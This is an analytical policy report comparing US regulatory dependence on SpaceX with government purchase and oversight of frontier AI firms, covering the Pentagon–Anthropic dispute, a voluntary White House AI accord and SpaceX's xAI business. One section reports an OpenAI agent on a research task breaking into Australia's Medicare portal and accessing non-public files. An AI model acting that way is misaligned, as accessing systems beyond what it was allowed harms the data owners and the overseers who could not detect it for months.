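SpaceX's expertise may also give it influence. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes the company's relations with the FAA as "conflict-ridden" but finds the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) much more accommodating. In 2021 the FCC let SpaceX move about 2,800 planned satellites to lower orbits despite competitors' objections, in an order that echoed many of the company's assurances. In March 2025 it waived limits on the satellites' radio power despite objections from AT&T and Verizon.

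The government depended on SpaceX whichever agency was regulating it, so dependence alone cannot explain the difference between agencies. The FCC's decisions mainly affected competing companies, while a mistake by the FAA could kill people. Phenomenal World attributes part of the contrast to the companies' different kinds of investors, which is hard to test. Its point about expertise is more convincing, because a regulator that gets most of its data from the company will struggle to contradict the company's conclusions.

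### What dependence can explain

No public document or official statement shows that NASA's or the Pentagon's needs changed an FAA enforcement decision. The closest evidence is NASA's seat in the July 2024 review. ProPublica's *We're Too Close to the Debris* (2026) reports that when the FAA approved 25 Texas launches a year, it also called Starship key to affordable delivery of "cargo and people to the Moon and Mars". This closely matches NASA's plans, but it appeared in a licensing decision, and promoting the industry is part of the FAA's legal role in licensing.

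The lack of such a document is only moderate evidence against dependence, because the FAA has redacted SpaceX's debris report and has never published the outcome of the $633,009 case.

The FAA's habits explain the everyday record more easily than dependence does. The agency prefers to correct companies, has few staff, and has treated companies the government hardly needed in much the same way. Whether it also sought a fine seems to have depended more on whether Dickson or Whitaker was running the agency. This conclusion is tentative because only three decisions on whether to fine SpaceX for breaking its licence are publicly known.

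Dependence could still rule out the harshest sanctions. Revoking the Falcon 9's licence would have left NASA without an American way to send crews to the space station, as any FAA Administrator would know. But the FAA grounded the rocket three times in 2024, twice for about two weeks, so dependence did not prevent short groundings. The agency has not faced a Falcon 9 violation serious enough to justify grounding the rocket for months.

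The same explanation does not work for Starship. ProPublica found that neither the FAA nor Duffy sought to suspend its licence after the 2025 breakups. A suspension would have delayed NASA's Moon plans but left no crew stranded. The FAA had also already grounded Starship for almost seven months in 2023. The FAA and Duffy may have held back because Coleman considered the risk acceptable, or out of political caution.

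A serious safety violation on a Falcon 9 would test whether dependence affects enforcement, especially while Vulcan and New Glenn are unavailable. The FAA would have to choose between enforcing its rules and keeping the government's main launch vehicle flying.

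## The US government as buyer and overseer of frontier AI

NASA and the Pentagon would need years to replace SpaceX, but in 2026 the Pentagon took a little over seven months to remove one of its main AI suppliers. It could do this because several American companies sell AI models of broadly similar ability. The government has much less formal regulatory power over these companies than over SpaceX, since no federal agency has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it.

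### What the government buys

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI firms. OpenAI signed in June, and in July the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Musk's xAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted prototypes for combat and office work, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision.

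The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at first. Even if it spent the full amount on each of the four companies, the $800 million total would be less than a seventh of the $5.9 billion in launches it awarded SpaceX in April 2025.

Civilian agencies got the same companies' models for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, agreed to prices of $1 with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google then charged each agency less than 50 cents, and xAI charged 42 cents. The companies presumably hoped that officials would rely on their models and pay more later. But GSA made it easier to switch by opening a service called USAi, where agencies could use models from several companies.

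NASA was SpaceX's anchor customer, but private investors and customers had already funded most of the development of the AI models the government bought. AI companies can therefore give up government work more easily than SpaceX could have in 2008.

The military's most widely available AI service is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to about three million staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon soon announced it would add models from xAI and OpenAI.

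Claude was more important in classified work. US intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of versions Anthropic made for national security customers. Claude also sorted and analysed intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the software company Palantir runs for the military. At the start of 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

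### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's contract terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human deciding to. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

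In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

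The Pentagon mainly argued that the government should decide, within the law, how to fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. The argument is serious because a commander cannot easily plan an operation around a company's permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

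Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, and he feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), relying on press reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

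A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Instead, on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats make more sense as bargaining tactics, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it.

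Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

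### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, and the courts reached different results.

| | Older procurement law | 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Also "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
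| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late 2026 | Court has blocked the designation | Designation in force, Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk. She noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. Its lawyers, she added, had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular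 AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The appeals court had to apply the broader 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing military needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September two of the three judges ruled that a supplier can be a risk under that law even if it has no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

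Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Katsas replied that Anthropic trains each new version and could change how it behaves, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. This is a better argument than Michael's claim about hidden back doors, and it identifies a way AI customers depend on their suppliers even after delivery. But the Pentagon and its contractors can test each new version before using it, and any AI company could train a model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

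The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered deliberate sabotage and deception, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her concern is reasonable, because the ruling lets the Pentagon threaten any AI company that wants to limit how the military uses its models with a severe penalty.

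The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin blamed Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court blamed Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Both probably contributed. The Pentagon had wanted the term for months, but merely wanting to change suppliers does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

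The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

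### How quickly the government could switch

On the day of Trump's order, GSA suspended Claude on USAi and the federal personnel office blocked it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department asked its staff to identify where they depended on Claude and what could replace it, which suggests that it had not kept a full list. There is no public sign that the loss stopped any agency from doing its main work. A court injunction suspended the order from 26 March, so these civilian agencies never had to manage without Claude for long.

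The Pentagon took longer. On 5 March it ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. In June it was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were also beginning to introduce frontier models adapted for military use.

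The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Pentagon missed its own target because Claude was built into several systems, but the removal still took only about 220 days from Trump's order. In contrast, after Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts in June 2025, officials concluded that they could not cancel most of them.

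The Pentagon could move this fast partly because it already had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had finished products and could serve as second sources. The seven months therefore reflect a switch between established suppliers. Bringing in a new one might have taken much longer, given that Anthropic's security vetting alone lasted 18 months.

The cost of the switch is harder to judge because the Pentagon has not published it. Nor has the Pentagon shown whether the replacements do the work as well as Claude did. Part of the expense fell on contractors, which had to find out where they used Claude and redesign products they sold to the military. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

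The government told the California court that the designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute.

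Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its own Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so most of that loss would have come from other customers. The government's power over an AI company therefore comes more from its ability to scare away other customers than from its own purchases. Anthropic had a legal interest in a high estimate, and the injunction prevented much of the damage. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute.

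No federal agency is publicly known to depend on a single AI model as of late 2026. The nearest case is Mythos, a model that Anthropic offered for defensive cybersecurity work in April. Within weeks, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it, and senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei. Less than two months earlier, Trump had written of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". The government apparently finds it hard to do without a company that leads in one important skill, but only until a competitor catches up.

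### Oversight by voluntary accord

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal licence for frontier AI comparable to a launch licence. A company does not have to show a regulator that a new model is safe enough before releasing it, and no agency can order a model out of use after an accident, as the FAA can ground a rocket. The Commerce Department has tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, more than three times the FAA's maximum for a launch violation. But California does not license models either, and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws.

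The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the Accord covers today's models as well as any future ones that surpass humans. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in February.

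The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December they and the White House set deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

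Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline may embarrass itself and displease the president, but it breaks no law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

Launch companies also investigate their own failures, but the FAA decides when their rockets may fly again. If an AI company's auditors find a serious problem, no one has the legal power to keep the model off the market. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due.

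The Accord could still be useful. Outside auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed, and Congress or an agency could build on common standards. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The government also signed the Accord with Anthropic while the Defense Department was calling the company a security risk. Trump's administration evidently trusted Anthropic enough to accept its safety promises, even as the Pentagon argued in court that it could not trust the company to supply a model. The Pentagon might answer that weapons and intelligence systems require more trust, but the Accord also covers the models Anthropic sells to everyone else.

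### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September.

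The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it, Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. The delay mattered because officials had no reason to check those systems until OpenAI disclosed the breach.

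When Starship broke up in January 2025, US air traffic controllers knew within minutes, even though SpaceX was slow to report it. Australia, by contrast, waited about three months for word of OpenAI's Medicare breach. Both OpenAI and Canberra contributed to the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal the delays in Canberra.

Australia was an OpenAI customer, but apparently a very small one. Its Treasury reportedly signed a one-year contract worth about A$50,000 in 2025. The government had a larger interest in OpenAI's investment. In December 2025 it welcomed the company's plan to help develop a data centre in Sydney worth about A$7 billion. Albanese still criticised OpenAI in front of other world leaders. By November his government was planning tighter rules, according to another Information Age article, *Australia plots AI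 crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

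## SpaceX as a frontier AI developer

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, so the government's main launch supplier is now also a frontier AI firm. An agency that wants to penalise the AI business may have to consider how the penalty would affect government launches. There is no public evidence that fear of losing launches has protected the AI business so far. But the Justice Department has tried to end a pollution lawsuit against the AI business, partly because the military uses Grok.

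### The merger and the stock listing

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it took over his social network, X, in March 2025. Because he controlled all three companies, SpaceX's accounts combine them even for the years before the mergers.

SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. By 4 August the price was about $125, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The new shareholders have little say in how Musk runs the company. Some shares carry ten votes each, which gave him 85.1 per cent of the votes when the company published its prospectus, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

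SpaceX now owns the Falcon rockets, Starship, Starlink, the Starshield military network, Grok and the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Starlink had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March, and about 117 million people a month used Grok's features.

| Business | 2025 revenue | 2025 operating profit or loss | Capital spending, April to June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
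| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| AI (Grok, X and data centres) | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $15.8 billion |

The 2025 figures come from the prospectus and the spending figures from the company's August results, which ICTbusiness' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe* also covers. SpaceX spent 13 times as much that quarter on facilities and equipment for AI as it did for its space business.

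### The rivals that rent its computers

SpaceX also rents computing power to companies that compete with Grok. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, the older of the Memphis data centres. Google signed a deal in June, according to The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company*. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, is also a customer.

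At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $15 billion a year, almost four times what the federal government paid it in 2025. One unnamed customer already accounted for 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion. That customer was probably Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

These deals reduce the government's share of SpaceX's revenue. If federal payments had stayed at their 2025 average of just under $1 billion a quarter, they would have made up about an eighth of second-quarter revenue, down from a fifth in 2025. The actual share may be higher because the Space Force placed large satellite orders in May.

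### The gas turbines at Southaven

No federal agency licenses AI models, and the White House Accord is voluntary, so SpaceX's AI business deals with regulators mainly over the electricity and satellites it needs. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis.

The Clean Air Act generally requires a company to get separate permits to build and operate a large stationary source of air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026. It alleges that they installed turbines without permits over the last five months of 2025, and that the plant had at least 27 turbines when the suit began, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's estimate that the turbines could emit about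 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged figure at more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The higher figure may cover more turbines.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it did not need permits for its turbines. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI says it relied on this advice, which is a better defence than SpaceX had for launching SN8 after the FAA had refused permission.

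The federal Environmental Protection Agency has been no stricter in practice. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reports that turbines were filmed running in February 2026 in violation of the agency's rules. The agency has not brought an enforcement case.

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls. It also wants xAI to pay the US Treasury penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost up to $45 million, about what SpaceX spent on AI facilities and equipment every six hours in the second quarter. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. An order to switch off the turbines could still hurt xAI more, because it would leave expensive computers without power.

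On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court did not have to follow that view and that the turbines were not mobile under the rules that apply in Mississippi. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Local residents are separately suing xAI and SpaceX over the plant's noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

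### The Justice Department steps in

The Justice Department asked Brown to end the NAACP's case, although the government was not a defendant. It submitted a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. He also warned that limits on energy or spare computing capacity could impair the tools that military and civilian staff use. xAI also told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

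Brown rejected the government's request on 19 October and called its national security argument irrelevant to the motion. She wrote that Congress let citizens enforce the Clean Air Act when regulators decline to, and that the government can block such a suit only by diligently pursuing its own case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States".

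The department argues that the power to enforce federal law, or decline to enforce it, belongs to the executive branch. If the courts agree, a president could stop citizens from enforcing the Act against any company, whether or not the government buys from it. The department also cites a letter from Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, who says a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

This is stronger evidence of a customer protecting its supplier than anything in the FAA's record. A senior Pentagon official described the military's need for the product in a court document, and government lawyers used that statement to try to end a pollution case. The closest parallel is Vandenberg, where the Air Force presented SpaceX's launches as federal activity.

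The need is less convincing. The Pentagon had finished removing Claude only weeks before, and it had OpenAI's and Google's models as well as Grok to replace it. Losing a second supplier so soon would be harder, and Grok may do targeting work that the others do not yet do. But a halt at Southaven would not necessarily take Grok away from the military, because SpaceX could leave its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice and run Grok on Colossus 1 instead. That would be expensive for SpaceX, but the expense is a commercial problem. The military probably needs only a small part of either data centre.

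The administration may also have had reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. It wants more AI data centres and fewer environmental restrictions, and a ruling against citizen suits would help many other companies.

### A million satellites for data centres

SpaceX hopes to avoid the shortage of electricity on the ground by putting AI computers in orbit, where they could run on sunlight. In January 2026 it asked the communications regulator, the FCC, for permission to operate up to a million satellites between 500 and 2,000 kilometres above Earth. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX now has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

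SpaceX expects to start deploying the new satellites as early as 2028. The FCC set much looser deadlines, which Smith (2026) lists in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the one million by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX met only the minimum until 2038, it would have to launch the last 500,000 at almost 700 a day. Even with all 456 Starship launches a year that it wants from Texas, each rocket would have to carry about 550 satellites, so the approved total is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

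Many of the objections concerned harm on the ground and in the atmosphere. DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER's *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026) asked the FCC to study all such projects together before deciding. The groups were worried about debris, light that would interfere with astronomy, and pollution from launches and burning satellites, according to Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026). The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, also asked for a review of these effects. The American Astronomical Society said the satellites would undermine decades of federal investment in telescopes.

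The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX had argued that NEPA did not apply, citing an executive order and Congress's 2023 amendments to the law, which exempt actions whose effects fall entirely outside US jurisdiction. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, or PEER (2026), replied that an action in space can still have effects inside the country. This is a strong reply, since people in the United States would see the satellites and many of the launches would take place there. But the FCC had already voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA, as SatNews reported on 1 October in *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

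The FCC has a reasonable legal case, because its main job is to license radio signals. But no other agency has clearly taken on the questions the FCC refused to consider. The FAA reviews launches, but it has proposed to waive NEPA too. Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, found that an earlier FCC ruling had left nobody responsible for light pollution from satellites.

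That earlier ruling is also the best evidence that SpaceX did not get special treatment. In July the FCC gave the same answer to objections against Reflect Orbital, a start-up planning one test satellite to reflect sunlight onto Earth at night. Morgan Lewis' account of the decision makes clear that the government had no comparable need for that company, since the FCC was licensing a demonstration. Blue Origin and Starcloud have also applied to build data centres in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *SWF publishes three FCC filings addressing recent applications for orbital data centers* (2026), but only SpaceX has approval so far. If the FCC later held SpaceX's competitors to a stricter standard, favouritism would become a more likely explanation for SpaceX's approval.

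### Whether the need for rockets can protect the AI business

Retaliation is the most direct way dependence could spread from one market to another. An agency might fear that if it shut a data centre, SpaceX would delay a crew flight or decline the next military launch. Musk's short-lived threat in June 2025 to retire the Dragon capsule gave officials some reason for this fear. He still controls the company, and its income from Starlink and AI customers makes it easier for SpaceX to give up government work.

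SpaceX's finances also link its AI business to the rest of the company. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. An analyst told NPR that AI was "basically eating up" Starlink's profits (*SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*, 2026). A government that needs SpaceX's rockets might hesitate to impose a penalty large enough to threaten the company's solvency, though an ordinary fine would be far too small to do that.

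Most of these matters are legally separate. If Brown orders the turbines to stop, her order will apply to the power plant and leave SpaceX's launch licences and contracts in force. The FAA grants those licences on grounds unrelated to air permits in Mississippi. If SpaceX refused to fly because of the pollution case, it would break its contracts and anger the agency whose permission it needs to launch Starlink satellites and, eventually, data centres. SpaceX's plans in orbit therefore also give it more to lose by retaliating.

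An agency can therefore fine the AI business, or a court can halt one of its plants, without putting a launch at legal risk. A ban on new federal contracts would be riskier, because such bans normally cover every division of a company. Officials can limit a ban to a single division, and with SpaceX they would almost certainly have to.

Separate agencies offer less protection when they all answer to the same president. At Southaven, the Environmental Protection Agency brought no case, the Pentagon supplied an argument for ending the NAACP's lawsuit, and the Justice Department made that argument in court. The lawsuit survived because Congress had let private citizens bring such cases and the judge did not have to weigh the military's needs. But the government based its argument on its need for Grok, and it has not publicly cited its need for rockets as a reason to spare the AI business.

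## What carries over to frontier AI, and which remedies would work

The US government can replace an AI supplier far more easily than SpaceX's rockets, so it has less reason to be lenient with AI companies. But it has fewer rules to enforce against them, and its officials have more trouble telling when a model has failed than when a rocket has. AI companies could therefore face a lenient regulator even if no agency depended on them.

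### How launch and AI differ

The last column of the table is an inference from the launch record, because nobody appears to have measured softened enforcement in AI.

| Feature | Launch | Frontier AI | Softened enforcement in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal suppliers | One for most crew and military flights | Several | Less likely |
| Time to switch | Years | About seven months for the Pentagon | Less likely |
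| Licence | FAA licence | No federal licence | More likely, through weak rules |
| Visibility of failure | Usually minutes | Sometimes months | More likely |
| People harmed | Neighbours, airline passengers | Users and strangers, often abroad | More likely |
| Government share of revenue | About 21% at SpaceX | About 1% at Anthropic | Unclear |
| Government experts | Many, at NASA and the Space Force | Fewer than the companies have | More likely |

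The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is some evidence that the leading models are close in quality. The Pentagon also has plenty of suppliers to choose from, having signed up eight companies in May, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks, according to Herbst (2026) in *The Charter*.

Events in June also suggest the leading companies are close in capability. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted public version, Fable 5. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models. Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine?* that within days the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 while agencies tested it. Officials apparently thought both companies had reached a similarly sensitive level at about the same time.

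Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government had in effect used export controls to ground them. It lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and early government access to future models. The government acted even though NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were reportedly using an earlier Mythos model.

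Ordinary oversight of frontier AI is much weaker. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. Mitchell reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that the order imposes no mandatory licence or permit. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes that the framework could lead to more substantial oversight. For now, an official who wants to be lenient with an AI company seldom has to waive a requirement.

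AI failures are also harder to notice, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed. Herbst reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI hand over documents on safety incidents.

Expertise is another weakness. The FAA can ask NASA and the Space Force for engineers who know rockets well. In AI, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, the leading laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do. He contrasts $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The private figure covers more than research, so the gap in research spending is smaller than it looks, but probably still large. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that gaps in expertise make it easier for an industry to capture its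 regulator, because lawmakers turn to the companies for advice.

The people a launch endangers are fairly easy to identify, and some are well organised. Pilots, conservation groups and the British government pressed the FAA to be stricter. A faulty AI model can harm people in many countries who never learn that a model was involved, so fewer of them will complain to a regulator.

The government's share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 25.2 per cent in 2023 to 20.9 per cent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). At Anthropic the share is about 1 per cent, according to Herbst, who cites the company's share prospectus. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). A company that earns so little from the government could refuse its terms, which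 makes purchasing a weak way to control it. But the government also has less to lose when a regulator acts against a company it buys little from.

### The case for the comparison

The launch market once looked competitive too, and as recently as 2020 the Pentagon gave more work to ULA than to SpaceX. A government with several good AI suppliers today could have only one five years from now, especially if agencies build their daily work around one company's agents. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that AI companies' valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly.

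Rivalry with China could make the government lenient toward AI companies even if none has a monopoly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies use this rivalry to argue for lighter rules. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could harm competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal rules to override them. Politicians have made the same argument for lighter launch rules, and it does not require the government to depend on any particular company.

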